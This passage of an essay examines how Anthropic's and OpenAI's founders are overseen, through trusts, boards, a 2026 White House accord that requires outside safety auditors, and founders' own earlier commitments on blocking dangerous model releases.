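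Anthropic defends the founders' control partly by appealing to who they are. In the filing, it calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the extra votes also had a practical purpose, which was to insulate the leaders from outside shareholders, who might object if the company passed up profits for safety. But the same votes would protect the founders if they put profit first and the shareholders wanted more caution.

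The trust is supposed to guard against that, but its strength is uncertain. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Founders helped select the first trustees. The four serving in October were national security expert Richard Fontaine, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. He also reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's employees used in 2023.

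Outsiders can't fully check how the trust works because its governing agreement isn't public, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out shortly before the filing. At that time one of the trust's four board seats was empty, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The three directors chosen by the trust could therefore have lost a vote to Amodei, his sister Daniela and the director elected by investors. Filling the seat would fix this only if the trustees chose someone prepared to vote against the founders.

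OpenAI's revised structure raises similar doubts. Since October 2025 its non-profit foundation has been able to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem by keeping Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, off the commercial board.

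The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment of September 2026, adds outside auditors to these arrangements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

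The companies have since accepted deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

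An auditor could still make it harder for a chief executive to mislead his board, because an outsider would have read the same test results. But each company hires its own auditor, who may not want to lose the client. The United States faced this problem in financial auditing after the energy company Enron collapsed, and in 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the auditors. The accord gives no public authority that job, so much depends on whether founders let the auditors see embarrassing results and whether directors act on them.

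The case for relying on institutions is stronger, because the evidence about founders' characters is weak and a rule also applies to their successors. But the events of 2023 show that legal power is not enough. The people who hold it also need information, independence and enough support to keep their positions after using it. Character matters most in choosing these people, and trustees, directors and auditors usually have long records in similar jobs from which to judge it. Bernanke, for example, ran a central bank for eight years, so there is little need to infer his independence from his student essays.

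### Holding leaders to what they said

Some early writing is useful even to a reader who has no opinion about the founder's personality. If he promised something, or proposed a standard for people in the position he now holds, others can ask him to meet it. They need to establish what he wrote, in what context, and what would count as meeting it. They don't need to know whether he was sincere or has changed since, because neither would cancel the promise or standard.

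Many early texts don't commit their writers to anything. Bankman-Fried's blog gave opinions about ethics, and Amodei's article about Iraq told other students what to do. A private proposal also binds its writer less than a public pledge does. Founders can change their minds, provided they explain why.

In his 2015 emails to Musk, Altman proposed a rule specific enough to use. The board would have to consent before the laboratory released technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI now has something similar. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general lets the company's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

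The power to halt a release is a weaker safeguard than a requirement to approve it first. Under Altman's 2015 proposal, a dangerous model would stay inside the laboratory until the board agreed to release it. Under the present rules, the chief executive can release it unless the committee steps in. If the overseeing body is slow or badly informed, the 2015 rule blocks the release and the present rules allow it. The proposal covered only technology that might endanger humanity, so a company with many products wouldn't have to wait for a vote on each one. A legislator could ask Altman to adopt the stricter rule for dangerous models or explain why he no longer supports it.

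Musk called governance "critical" in 2015, when he was the one giving the money. Investors in SpaceX, who can't remove him, could ask what protection he would have demanded in their place.

The method also works on statements founders make while running their companies. Altman said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it. Outsiders can ask him to publish that case before each major release. Amodei wants a public regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing one. Anthropic could now give its board the power to block releases, without waiting for Congress to create a regulator.
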